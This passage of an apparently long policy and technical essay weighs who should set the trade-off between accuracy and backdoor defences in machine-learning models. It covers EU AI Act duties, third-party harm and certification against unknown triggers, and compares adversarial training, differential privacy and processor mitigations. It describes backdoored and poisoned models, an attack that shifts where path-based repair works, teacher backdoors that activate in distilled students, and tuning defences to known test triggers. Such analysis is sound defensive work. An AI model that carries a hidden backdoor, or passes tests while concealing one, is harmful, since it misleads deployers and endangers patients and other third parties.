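| CIFAR-10, 250 | 77% | 3.3% | 74% | 1.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 50 | 63% | 2.5% | 46% | 2.8% |
| SVHN, 2,500 | 96% | 2.5% | 96% | 14% |
| SVHN, 250 | 89% | 4.3% | 89% | 63% |
| SVHN, 50 | 82% | 16% | 76% | 60% |

The repair doesn't reduce accuracy when it uses 2,500 pictures, but with only 50, the CIFAR-10 model loses more than 20 points of accuracy. The attack success rate is about the same in both cases.

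The choice of t is less useful to deployers as an adjustable setting than it seems. Most models between t = 0.1 and t = 0.9 had already lost the backdoor, while accuracy is usually lowest near the middle. The best choice is therefore a point just far enough from one end to remove the backdoor, but a deployer without the trigger can't tell where that is. Zhao and colleagues used t = 0.7 for another network on SVHN.

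An attacker can also move the safe region. Zhao and colleagues tried an attack that first trains a path on which every model is backdoored, then releases the two models at its ends. The repair still worked, but mainly between t = 0.25 and t = 0.75. With 2,500 clean pictures, the repaired model at t = 0.27 was 90% accurate, and the attack succeeded 3.8% of the time. A deployer who used t = 0.1, the best point in the earlier test, might have kept the backdoor.

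Most people download only one model. When only one model is available, Zhao and colleagues fine-tune a copy and join the original to it with a path. In their example, a model a quarter of the way along the path was free of the backdoor, but the fine-tuned copy was too, and it was more accurate, so the path added nothing. Zhao and colleagues write of giving "users" the power to repair models, but these users have the weights and some clean data, so they are closer to downstream developers than to most deployers.

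### Adjusting a model while it runs

Some image classifiers let the deployer change the trade-off for each input. They were built to resist adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that fool an ordinary model, so their results don't show how well this approach would work against backdoors.

In *Once-for-All Adversarial Training* (2020), the model receives with each picture a number that sets how much weight it gives to resisting attacks. It is trained on many values of this number, and it keeps separate internal statistics for ordinary and altered pictures so that learning one kind doesn't worsen its performance on the other. Anyone running the trained model can then change the number to trade ordinary accuracy for robustness, without retraining. *A Fast and Efficient Conditional Learning for Tunable Trade-Off* (2022) criticises the extra training time and memory this method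 takes, and proposes a faster version in which the number rescales noise in the network.

A similar control for backdoors would let a deployer use the cautious setting for payments and the accurate one for film recommendations. But the backdoor would still be in the model file at the accurate setting. An attacker who could change the setting could reactivate the backdoor, and a downstream developer who fine-tuned the model might pass it on. Using two separate models, one cleaned and one not, would give the deployer the same choice and make it easier to block the uncleaned one from important tasks.

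### Harm to third parties

A deployer may know what harm an attack could do and still ignore much of it, because that harm falls on other people. A pedestrian hit by a delivery robot, for example, is neither the deployer nor an end user. NIST points out that the people an AI system harms are not always its direct users.

Suppose three quarters of the harm from an attack falls on others, and the deployer counts only its own share. It will then fine-tune only if an attack is at least about 620 times as harmful as a mistake, rather than 156 times. If an attack is 400 times as harmful, the nine attacks that the defence stops each year would do as much harm as 3,600 mistakes, so stopping them justifies 1,400 extra mistakes. But the deployer counts only 900 of the 3,600, which is fewer than the 1,400 extra, so it leaves the backdoor in place.

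This calculation assumes that the deployer bears all the harm from ordinary mistakes. In a hospital, though, patients suffer from both wrong diagnoses and attacks. If patients bear three quarters of each harm, the threshold stays at 156. The hospital's choice is distorted only if it bears a larger share of one harm than of the other. It could even choose too much security if attacks would embarrass it while ordinary mistakes go unnoticed.

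Upstream developers have the same problem, often a worse one, because they are further from the harm. Still, third-party harm is the most serious objection to leaving the choice entirely to deployers. Better information wouldn't solve this problem, because the deployer in the example has all the numbers and still makes a choice that is wrong for everyone else. Somebody would have to make the deployer pay for the harm to others or restrict what it may choose.

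### What the deployer doesn't know

Deployers are clearly best placed to estimate only two of the rule's six quantities, H and L. They depend on other people for p and a, and NIST warns that developers may not disclose how they measured risk.

Under Jeffrey's division of labour, the developer could publish the accuracy loss on a never-poisoned twin and the results of tests with planted backdoors, and the deployer could add its own estimates of harm. But the developer's numbers may already contain value judgements. Rudner had already argued that a scientist who reports a probability has to accept the hypothesis that the probability is correct. Jeffrey replied that scientists need not accept that hypothesis either, but he admitted that supplying probabilities would be hard in practice.

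Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, shows how such judgements get into the data. In 1978, toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats given dioxin. Pathologists evaluated the same liver slides three times between 1978 and 1990 and counted a different number of tumours each time. In the last evaluation, seven experts had to settle their disagreements by majority vote.

Pathologists who count doubtful cases as harmless make dioxin look safer and put public health at risk, while those who count them as tumours may lead regulators to set needlessly strict rules that industry has to pay for. A regulator who sees only the totals can't tell how the pathologists counted the doubtful cases.

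A developer who tests for backdoors has to judge doubtful cases too, such as whether an attack succeeded when the model first refuses a harmful request and then partly complies. She also decides which triggers to test and how many times to repeat each test. If she is lenient, the published attack success rate after the defence will be lower, and a deployer who uses it in the rule will overestimate the value of the defence. Publishing the individual results and her scoring rules along with the average would help.

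Standard forms could make such figures easier to find and compare. In July 2026, NIST released draft guidance and templates for publicly documenting AI systems. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes another NIST draft, a four-stage method for organisations that want to design their own tests instead of using one-size-fits-all ones. A deployer could use this method to measure the accuracy loss on its own tasks, but would still need planted backdoors to estimate attack success.

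### End users

Letting deployers set the trade-off doesn't give a choice to end users, who usually can't see the setting. A doctor may notice that her hospital's model makes more mistakes than it used to, but not know that a defence is the reason.

One deployer's end users can also have different needs. A radiologist deciding on surgery and a researcher sorting old scans may use the same hospital model, much as Jeffrey's physician and vet use the same vaccine. If the upstream developer shouldn't choose one setting for every deployer, the hospital probably shouldn't choose one for every user either.

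The hospital could let each doctor adjust the model's defence, but most doctors know even less than the hospital about the chance of a backdoor. Some would probably turn the defence down to get better answers, and the risk would fall on their patients. If the model can send email or run code, one user's choice could expose everyone else on the same system.

A safer arrangement would have the deployer publish the setting, explain who chose it and why, and let end users ask for more protection but not less. This fits NIST's view that transparency should cover who made deployment decisions and how. But even extra protection can harm others. For example, a doctor who switches to a more secure but less accurate model accepts more wrong diagnoses on her patients' behalf.

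## The case for a legal or industry minimum

Developers and deployers who choose freely have little reason to consider harm to strangers, and buyers who can't measure attack success can't reward a supplier for lowering it. A public rule could address both problems by setting a minimum level of protection and requiring developers to disclose how they reached it. Developers or deployers could then choose any level above the minimum.

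### Liability and minimum standards

An alternative to a minimum is to let developers choose their own defences and make them pay for any harm afterwards. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell argued that liability works well if the people who create a risk understand it better than a regulator does, but badly if they couldn't afford to pay for the harm or would probably never face a lawsuit.

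Suppose a small firm has assets of €2 million, and an attack through its model could do €20 million of harm. The firm can lose only its assets, a tenth of the harm. If victims trace only one such attack in four back to the model, the firm's expected payment is €500,000 per attack, a fortieth of the harm. The real share traced may be lower, because a wrong answer caused by a backdoor looks much like an ordinary mistake. But developers understand their own models far better than a regulator could, which is a reason to keep any rule general. Shavell thought it was often best to use regulation and liability together.

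Another economist, Hayne Leland, showed in *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979) that when buyers can't judge quality, a minimum standard can make people better off by keeping out the worst sellers. He also warned that an industry allowed to set its own standard may well set it too high, since a demanding standard limits competition. Large AI developers might likewise favour security tests that smaller ones can't afford.

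### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 comes closest to a binding minimum. Its main requirements apply to high-risk systems, which include many of those used in hiring, policing and medicine. Most of these requirements fall on the provider, the company that develops a system (or has it developed) and sells it under its own name. An app that sorts holiday photographs is not high-risk, so its developer does not have to meet these requirements.

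*Article 15*, as published on the European Commission's page, requires high-risk systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". Where appropriate, the provider must take measures against the poisoning of training data and of "pre-trained components used in training". A backdoored teacher seems to count as such a component even if none of its weights end up in the student.

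Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no limit on attack success or lost accuracy. Under Recital 74, an explanatory passage of the Act, the appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity depends on the system's purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. The Act also requires the European Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to achieve both accuracy and security, but it doesn't say which should take priority when a defence improves one at the expense of the other. The state of the art is a weak guide, because researchers have tested most backdoor defences on small images and with triggers they already knew. Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify shortcomings in these provisions and want machine-learning research to inform the standards and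 benchmarks that will specify what the provisions require.

The Act is more specific about disclosure. The provider has to declare the system's accuracy, and how it was measured, in the instructions for use. The European Commission's *Article 13* page adds that the instructions must cover robustness and cybersecurity, along with any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect them.

However, suppliers have to provide metrics only for accuracy. Suppose one supplier declares 94% accuracy for an uncleaned model, another declares 92% for a cleaned one, and both describe their security in prose. The duty to declare accuracy could then make the uncleaned model look better, because buyers can compare the percentages but have no comparable figures for security. Requiring suppliers to report accuracy before and after the defence, and the results of planted-backdoor tests, would make the comparison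 fairer.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a week before that date the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or policing, have to comply from 2 December 2027. Systems that come under EU product-safety law, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028.

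Under the Omnibus, the AI Act's requirements will not apply directly to machinery, which would probably include a delivery robot. The Commission has to write matching requirements into the machinery rules by 2 August 2028.

A system already on the market before its deadline doesn't have to meet the new requirements until its design changes significantly. This could discourage providers from removing a suspected backdoor, because retraining the model might count as a significant change and oblige them to meet every requirement for high-risk systems. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

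### When somebody modifies a system or a model

Under Article 25 of the Act, a company becomes a system's provider, and takes on the provider's duties, if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 25* page includes the Omnibus changes. The original provider now has to tell the new one about known limitations and failure modes, and give it technical access for testing. But it owes none of this if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one.

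A deployer that cleans a purchased model itself may therefore become the provider, which makes retraining a risky way for deployers to set the trade-off between accuracy and defence. A provider could avoid this problem by having several versions of its model assessed at the start, each with a different level of defence. The Act allows for changes the provider planned in advance, so a deployer could probably switch between those versions without taking on the provider's duties.

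Different rules apply to general-purpose models. The European Commission normally counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, images from text or video from text. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) also cover people who modify such models. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a modifier becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

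Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* gives the threshold for a modifier who can't find out or estimate the original figure. For an ordinary general-purpose model, it is a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²² operations. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens takes

6 × 7,000,000,000 × 10,000,000 = 4.2 × 10¹⁷ operations

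That is about 80,000 times below the threshold. Computing power may be a reasonable measure of how much a model's abilities have changed, but it is a poor indicator of whether somebody has added a backdoor. Microsoft's Lazarus technique, for example, requires no retraining.

The threshold may be less rigid than the FAQ suggests. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) describes it as a presumption within a case-by-case assessment. The guidelines also don't bind the courts. The European Commission (2025) acknowledged while preparing them that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

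### Secure defaults and voluntary standards

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, also from 2024, covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU. Manufacturers must check the third-party components they build in and sell their products in a secure default configuration, though a business customer who orders a tailor-made product can agree to something else. Unlike the voluntary secure-by-design guidance from CISA and its partners, the Act is legally binding, but it was written for software in general. It is unclear whether a court would treat the choice between a cleaned and an uncleaned model as a matter of configuration.

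Under the Omnibus, a high-risk AI system that meets the conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 of the AI Act. It still has to meet the requirements on accuracy and robustness.

The UK government published its voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI in January 2025. The code divides its duties mainly among developers, system operators (the deployers) and data custodians, who control the data. It is more specific than the AI Act about downloaded models. An operator that uses a poorly documented model should justify the decision in writing, assess the risk, add other controls and share the documentation with end users. Developers and operators should rerun evaluations on any released model they intend to use. Developers should also publish cryptographic hashes so that others can check that a model file is unchanged.

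The European standards body ETSI turned the code into a technical specification in April 2025 and then into a European standard, EN 304 223, which it announced in January 2026. Companies have to follow it only if a law or contract requires them to, but a hospital could write it into a contract now, before the AI Act's requirements apply.

NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning defines the main kinds of poisoning but imposes no duties. It says organisations may have to accept trade-offs between accuracy, robustness and other qualities, and should set priorities according to the system and its use. It also treats protection against poisoned models from suppliers as an open problem.

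| Text | Does it bind? | Who has to act | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 15 | Yes | Providers of high-risk systems | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 25 | Yes | Companies that modify or supply parts of high-risk systems | The same dates |
| Guidelines on general-purpose models | No, but they show how the Commission reads the Act | Providers and modifiers of general-purpose models | The underlying duties began on 2 August 2025 |
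| Cyber Resilience Act | Yes | Manufacturers of software and devices | Reporting duties from 11 September 2026, most others from 11 December 2027 |
| UK code and ETSI standard | No | Developers, system operators and data custodians | Available since 2025 and 2026 |
| NIST taxonomy | No | Nobody | Available since March 2025 |

None of these texts gives a number for acceptable accuracy loss or attack success.

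A single limit for every model would be hard to defend. A universal 5% limit on attack success would fail the harmless model from Wen and colleagues' tests, which gave the attacker's answer a quarter of the time by chance. If the rule also limited accuracy loss, a company using a scanpath model like those in Romero and colleagues' tests would have to start from another model, because the only defence that stopped the attack also made the model useless. That may be the right outcome, but the rule would then affect which model a company chooses more than how it cleans one.

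### A hospital with a distilled classifier

Suppose a small firm downloads a large image classifier, distils it into a smaller one that looks for tumours in scans, and sells the result to a hospital in the EU. The downloaded classifier has a backdoor that nobody has noticed.

The firm's product almost certainly falls in the high-risk category, which covers software that is itself a medical device and needs an independent assessment before sale (International Bar Association, *AI based medical devices*). The Commission published draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems in May 2026 (Mayer Brown, 2026).

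If the firm puts the classifier on the market after 2 August 2028 and the law has not changed again by then, the duties fall as follows.

| Party | What it owes | What it does not owe |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher of the teacher | Information and technical help under a written agreement, if it supplies the model commercially | Anything under that provision, if the teacher is an open-source image classifier |
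| Small firm | Appropriate accuracy and security, measures against model poisoning, technical documentation, instructions stating the accuracy | A particular attack success rate, or the accuracy before its defence |
| Hospital | Use according to the instructions, trained staff to oversee the system, monitoring, logs for at least six months | Its own search for backdoors |

The publisher of the teacher model had the best chance of preventing the backdoor but probably has the fewest legal duties. Article 25 exempts suppliers of open-source components from the written agreement, unless the component is a general-purpose model. An image classifier doesn't generate language, images or video, so it doesn't meet the Commission's usual test for a general-purpose model.

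The law is unclear even when the teacher is a general-purpose model. Article 25 covers models that are "used or integrated in" a high-risk system, and a teacher that only supplied answers during training may not count as either. According to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI, was still drafting guidelines in mid-2026 on how responsibilities divide along the supply chain.

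Most of the burden therefore falls on the small firm, which chose the teacher and set the trade-off but may have little money or clean data. For a small company, the Act caps fines for breaching these duties at €15 million or 3% of annual turnover, whichever is lower, so a firm with a turnover of €2 million can be fined at most €60,000. Authorities can also order a system off the market, and that threat is probably a stronger incentive.

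According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the hospital must stop using the classifier and tell the supplier and the authorities if it has reason to think the classifier is dangerous even when staff follow the instructions. A dormant backdoor gives the hospital no such reason. The hospital can check the declared accuracy on its own scans, but it can't check attack success without the trigger. Checking accuracy also takes a lot of scans. If the true accuracy is 92%, a test on 1,000 scans has a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way, and reducing that to 1 point takes about 2,800 scans.

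Patients learn the least. Article 26 requires deployers to tell people when certain high-risk systems help make decisions about them, but this duty applies to stand-alone systems and not to medical devices as such. Injured patients may be able to sue the firm under the EU's revised product liability rules, which treat software as a product and cover products sold after 9 December 2026. They would need evidence that the classifier was defective.

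The Cyber Resilience Act doesn't apply here because it excludes medical devices. The hospital would learn more if both sides followed the UK code, since the hospital would have to justify relying on a poorly documented teacher and the firm would have to rerun evaluations on it.

The rules for this case may also change before they apply. The Omnibus lets the Commission limit the AI Act's requirements where product law already gives equal protection. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* describes a separate proposal from December 2025 that would make medical-device law the main framework. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* explains that the AI Act's high-risk requirements would then no longer apply directly to medical devices, and the Commission would have to set AI requirements under device law.

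### Certifying against an unknown trigger

Critics of a legal minimum can object that nobody can certify a model against an unknown trigger. An assessor could plant a backdoor in a copy of the hospital's classifier, have the firm clean the copy, and try the trigger on 1,000 scans. If the attack never succeeds, she can be 95% confident that its success rate is below about 0.3% (3 divided by the number of tries). But this limit applies only to the trigger she planted. Another trigger might still work every time, and some backdoors may be undetectable in principle.

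This argument is strong against a rule that guarantees a maximum attack success rate, but much weaker against rules about process. Food inspectors can check that a kitchen keeps its fridges cold, even though they don't certify that every meal is free of bacteria. Similarly, a rule could require the firm to record where its teacher came from, check the teacher's file against the publisher's hash and test the finished student for backdoors.

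Provenance records also help when a researcher discovers a backdoor in a popular teacher, because somebody then has to find every model distilled from it. The AI Act already requires providers' technical documentation to describe any third-party pre-trained systems they used, but that documentation is for authorities and assessors, and the hospital may never see it. Adding the teacher's name and hash to the instructions for use would take little work and let each hospital check whether its own model is affected.

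Under process rules, a company can complete all the paperwork for a backdoored model. A provenance record or signature doesn't prove that the teacher is harmless. Hospitals might also trust a certified model more than they should. A certificate should therefore list the tests the assessor ran, so that nobody mistakes it for a guarantee that the model has no backdoor.

### Tuning to the test

Once a test becomes compulsory, developers have a reason to optimise for it. Volkswagen did this deliberately with its diesel cars, whose software recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. US regulators exposed the practice in 2015. A backdoored model can similarly pass a test without its developer knowing about the backdoor, like the teacher models whose backdoors became active only in their students.

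Tuning a defence to known triggers can also make the accuracy loss needed for security look smaller than it is, as Xu and colleagues' tests of ANP showed. A firm that knows which triggers the assessor will use can choose the setting that loses less accuracy and pass, without being protected against other triggers.

An assessor can make it harder for a firm to prepare for the test by choosing triggers at random after the firm has fixed its defence, keeping some secret and changing them every year. She should test the student model as well as the teacher, and repeat the test after retuning. The firm could still prepare for the types of trigger assessors usually choose, but it would have to prepare for many at once, which is closer to real protection than passing a test with one known trigger, such as a sticker.

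### The cost to small developers

An assessment costs about the same whether a firm supplies five hospitals or 500. At an illustrative price of €50,000, that is €10,000 per hospital for the smaller firm and €100 for the larger one. Small firms may leave the market, and hospitals would then depend on a few large suppliers.

Small firms may also lose more accuracy for the same security, since they tend to have smaller clean datasets. If a rule made everyone use fine-pruning, for example, a small firm's product could become noticeably worse than a large competitor's.

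The Omnibus lets small and medium-sized companies use a simplified form for their technical documentation and scale their quality-management systems to their size. But they still have to provide the same level of protection, and White & Case points out that this leaves many of the substantive requirements in place. This seems right, because a backdoor in a small firm's classifier can harm a patient as badly as one in a large firm's.

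Sharing the fixed costs of testing would be a better remedy. A public laboratory could test popular teacher models and publish the results. Each firm would still have to test its own student model, but it could use the laboratory's test software. Lawmakers could also narrow the open-source exemption for large companies that publish widely used models, without placing the same duties on someone who uploads a class project.

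## Who sets the trade-off in other security defences

Other security defences also make a system less accurate, slower or less useful. Some have been used for years, so there is evidence of what happens when developers, users or public bodies choose the level of protection.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training protects a model against adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs. An attacker can use them without tampering with the model. In the usual test on CIFAR-10, the attacker may change each colour value in a picture by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, which people hardly notice. The public leaderboard RobustBench lists an ordinary network that classifies 94.78% of clean pictures correctly but none of the altered ones.

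In adversarial training, the developer searches for the most harmful small change to each training picture and trains the model to answer correctly despite it. I-BAU, the backdoor defence described earlier, works in a similar way. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, proposed a version called TRADES, which minimises

loss = CE(output for x, correct label of x) + (1/λ) · [maximum over x′ near x: difference between the outputs for x and x′]

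The first term rewards correct answers to ordinary pictures, and the second rewards giving the same answer to a picture and its altered copies. The weight 1/λ sets how much the second term counts.

Zhang and his co-authors use a toy example to show how the two aims can conflict. A line is divided into short segments whose correct labels alternate between "yes" and "no". A classifier that labels every unaltered point correctly can be made to fail on any of them, because an attacker can push the point into the next segment. A classifier that always answers "yes" is right only half the time, but no attack can change its answer.

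They then trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different weights.

| Weight 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raises accuracy under attack by 18.2 points. Raising it from 1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by another 5.3 points but raises accuracy under attack by only 6.0. On MNIST's handwritten digits, raising the weight over the same range lowers clean accuracy by just 0.3 points, probably because the task is easier.

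#### Is the conflict inherent?

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that a loss of accuracy may be unavoidable. In their example task, one strong clue points to the correct label 95% of the time, and many weak clues are each only slightly better than chance. The average of the weak clues is right more than 99% of the time, but an attacker who can shift each weak clue a little can make that average point to the wrong label.

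They proved that if a classifier for this task makes ordinary mistakes at a rate of δ,

accuracy under attack ≤ 0.95 / (1 − 0.95) · δ = 19δ

A classifier with 99% clean accuracy gets at most 19% right under attack, and one with 96% gets at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong clue gets 95% right both on clean data and under attack. More training data can't remove this trade-off, because it comes from the task itself.

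Real pictures may not be like this. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) found that the closest two CIFAR-10 training pictures with different labels differ by 0.212 in at least one colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The attacker can change each value by at most 0.031.

They also proved that a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and robust if every two classes are at least 2r apart and the attacker can move a picture by at most r. The classifier chooses the class nearest to the picture. An attacked picture is still within r of its own class and at least r from every other, so the correct class remains the nearest or, at worst, ties.

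Building this classifier would require knowing every possible picture in each class, which nobody does. The proof shows that a good classifier exists but not how to train one. Yang and colleagues blame current training methods for the loss of accuracy and found that dropout, a standard technique against overfitting, helped. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes another method, which adds unlabelled pictures to TRADES and labels them with an ordinary model's predictions.

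Progress since then partly supports Yang and colleagues. An influential 2018 model scores 87.14% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 44.04% under attack, according to RobustBench. The leading model, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), scores 93.68% and 73.71%. It was still first in the rankings listed in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026). Its training used 300 million extra synthetic images.

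Bartoldson and his co-authors predict that accuracy under attack will level off at about 90%. They estimate that people would also reach only about 90%, because some attacks change a picture so much that its original label no longer fits. Models are further from that limit on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, the top model in RobustBench's ranking gets 75.22% of clean pictures right and 42.66% under attack.

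#### Who chooses the weight

The developer chooses the weight between accuracy and robustness during training, and a deployer normally has to accept it. Deployers can at least compare models on RobustBench, which publishes clean accuracy and accuracy under attack for each model it lists.

The ranking uses only accuracy under attack. On CIFAR-100, the third-ranked model scores 83.08% on clean pictures and 41.80% under attack. It ranks below the leader because it is 0.86 points worse under attack, even though it is nearly 8 points better on clean pictures and many deployers would probably prefer it.

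A leaderboard that rewards only robustness may encourage developers to give up accuracy for a very small gain in robustness. In *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025), training an existing method against stronger attacks lowered its final clean accuracy from 82.05% to 78.82% and raised its accuracy under attack from 50.70% to 51.09%.

The loss is also much larger than the published scores suggest. The leading CIFAR-10 model is only 1.1 points less accurate than the ordinary network on the same leaderboard, but that network is much smaller. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models with ordinary models of the same or a similar design. The robust models were on average 7.6 points less accurate in the standard CIFAR-10 test and 17.5 points less accurate on CIFAR-100. These figures are approximate because Bunzel had to use a related design for about half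 the models.

Bunzel suggests that a company might accept a 2-point loss in accuracy as an insurance premium but find a model unusable after a 10-point loss. Someone choosing a model therefore needs to know how large the loss is. Never-poisoned twins provide that information for backdoor defences.

Public testing has also corrected some claims about how well defences work. Zhang and colleagues reported 56.6% accuracy under attack for their larger TRADES model, but the stronger attacks on RobustBench reduced this to 53.08%. Another defence scored 18.5% under the standard attacks and 7.4% under a more persistent one. Developers still choose the level of protection, but outsiders can check it even without a legal minimum.

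### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what a published statistic or a trained model can reveal about any one person. It works by adding random noise to the calculation. The guarantee is that for any two datasets that differ only in one person's record, and for any possible set of results,

probability with her record ≤ e^ε · probability without her record + δ

Epsilon (ε) sets the strength of the protection, and a smaller value is safer. Delta (δ) is a tiny allowance for exceptions.

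Suppose a statistics office publishes the number of people over 80 in a village. With the simplest kind of noise, the published number is off by 1/ε on average, which is one person when ε is 1 and ten people when ε is 0.1. An error of ten hardly matters for a city but makes the village's figure useless.

If δ is negligible and a snooper starts out 50% sure that a particular person is in the data, the published result can raise his certainty to at most 73% when ε is 1, and to at most 52.5% when ε is 0.1. The statistics office can therefore state how much privacy it gives up for each gain in accuracy, even if it knows nothing about the snooper.

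#### The 2020 US census

The US Census Bureau used differential privacy for the detailed 2020 figures that states need to redraw voting districts. It added no noise to the state population totals, which decide how many seats in Congress each state gets.

A committee inside the Census Bureau set ε. It was made up "solely of senior career executives", according to the bureau's newsletter *New DAS Phase*. Staff presented the trade-off to the committee before it chose the settings for the first trial data, as described in the National Academies' *Disclosure Avoidance in the 2020 Census* (2020).

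The Census Bureau then released several rounds of trial data. It ran more than 600 experiments before the last round (*New Demonstration Data Will Feature Higher Privacy-loss Budget, Satisfies Redistricting Accuracy Targets*, 2021). The final figures in the table come from the bureau's *Disclosure Avoidance System Production Parameters Metrics*.

| Version | ε for people | ε for housing | Total |
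|---|---|---|---|
| First four trial releases | 4.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| April 2021 trial release | 10.3 | 1.9 | 12.2 |
| Final setting, June 2021 | 17.14 | 2.47 | 19.61 |

When ε is 19.61, e^ε is more than 300 million, so the overall guarantee by itself rules out very little. But that guarantee is a worst case for all the redistricting statistics together, and any single figure has much stronger protection.

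Ron Jarmin, the bureau's acting director, said the settings "strike the best balance" between detailed statistics and privacy, as News Center Maine reported. He credited years of research and feedback from people who use the data. Both revisions of ε favoured accuracy, probably in part because researchers and officials could find errors in the trial data and complain, while a resident whose record had become easier to infer would not have known. Developers of AI models face similar pressure to favour accuracy.

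The committee's approach lasted only until June 2026, when the Commerce Department, which oversees the bureau, banned adding noise to statistics. Montana Public Radio's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) reports that the bureau now has to publish less detailed figures or withhold some. A department spokesperson said that indiscriminate use of noise had undermined confidence in the statistics. John Abowd, a former chief scientist at the bureau, expects most mapmakers to find the resulting redistricting data unusable.

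Bureau officials have since conceded that the ban will prevent them from publishing some data, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*. A public body can choose a level openly and with expert advice, but its political superiors can still overturn the choice. The ban also suggests that a legal minimum for backdoor defences should not require or forbid particular methods.

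#### A social choice

Abowd and Schmutte (2018), in *An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices*, treat the choice of ε as a question of how society should use a limited resource. They argue that a statistics office should raise accuracy until the public would lose as much from a further fall in privacy as it would gain from more accurate figures. To apply this rule, the office has to know how much people value both, and Abowd and Schmutte acknowledge that the evidence is limited.

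The choice is social because everyone in the census gets the same ε, and no resident can choose more privacy for herself. A developer who publishes a single cleaned model also makes one choice for all its users. If she publishes several versions, the case for a collective decision rests more on harm to third parties.

A company left to choose the trade-off can provide too much protection rather than too little. *Suboptimal Provision of Privacy and Statistical Accuracy When They are Public Goods* (2019), a later paper by Abowd, Schmutte and two colleagues, models a firm that sells statistics with a differential-privacy guarantee. The firm makes the statistics less accurate than would be best for society because it can't charge for all the benefits of accuracy. Backdoor defences may well be different, since customers can see a model's accuracy but not its security.

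#### A private language model

Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma*, trained a language model with a billion parameters using differential privacy. They limited how far any one example could change the weights and added noise to each update. They chose an ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. If somebody's details appear in several sequences, the combined guarantee for those sequences is weaker.

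The team compared VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a non-private model of similar size, and with GPT-2, which is from 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E, easy science questions | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| HellaSwag, choosing how a text continues | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

Sinha and colleagues say that private models are now about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier. VaultGemma used Gemma 2's data and training recipe, so some of the gap may have other causes. Comparing VaultGemma with a non-private model trained in the same way would give a better estimate of how much privacy reduces usefulness.

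Users also get less accurate written answers. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), VaultGemma's average factual-accuracy score was 43.2% on AI topics, compared with 51.9% for Gemma 3 1B. On science topics, the scores were 39.5% and 50.4%.

In return, the team found no memorised text when they tested VaultGemma on about a million samples of training data, while every non-private Gemma model had memorised some. Google chose the level of privacy, but deployers can choose between the private and non-private models. The people whose writing is in the training data have no say in that choice, although the privacy guarantee exists to protect them.

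### Processor defences

In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two kinds of processor flaw. To save time, a processor guesses which instructions will come next and runs them early. If the guess is wrong, it discards the results, but traces remain in the cache, a small, fast memory. A malicious program can detect those traces by timing its own memory accesses, and may be able to work out another program's passwords or encryption keys.

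Software and hardware makers responded by restricting the guesses or clearing the traces, which slows the computer. In *Performance Evolution of Mitigating Transient Execution Attacks* (2022), Jonathan Behrens, Adam Belay and Frans Kaashoek measured the slowdown on several generations of processor. For work that relies heavily on the operating system, it fell by as much as a factor of ten, to about 3% on recent processors. A test of JavaScript, the language that runs in web pages, still ran about 20% slower.

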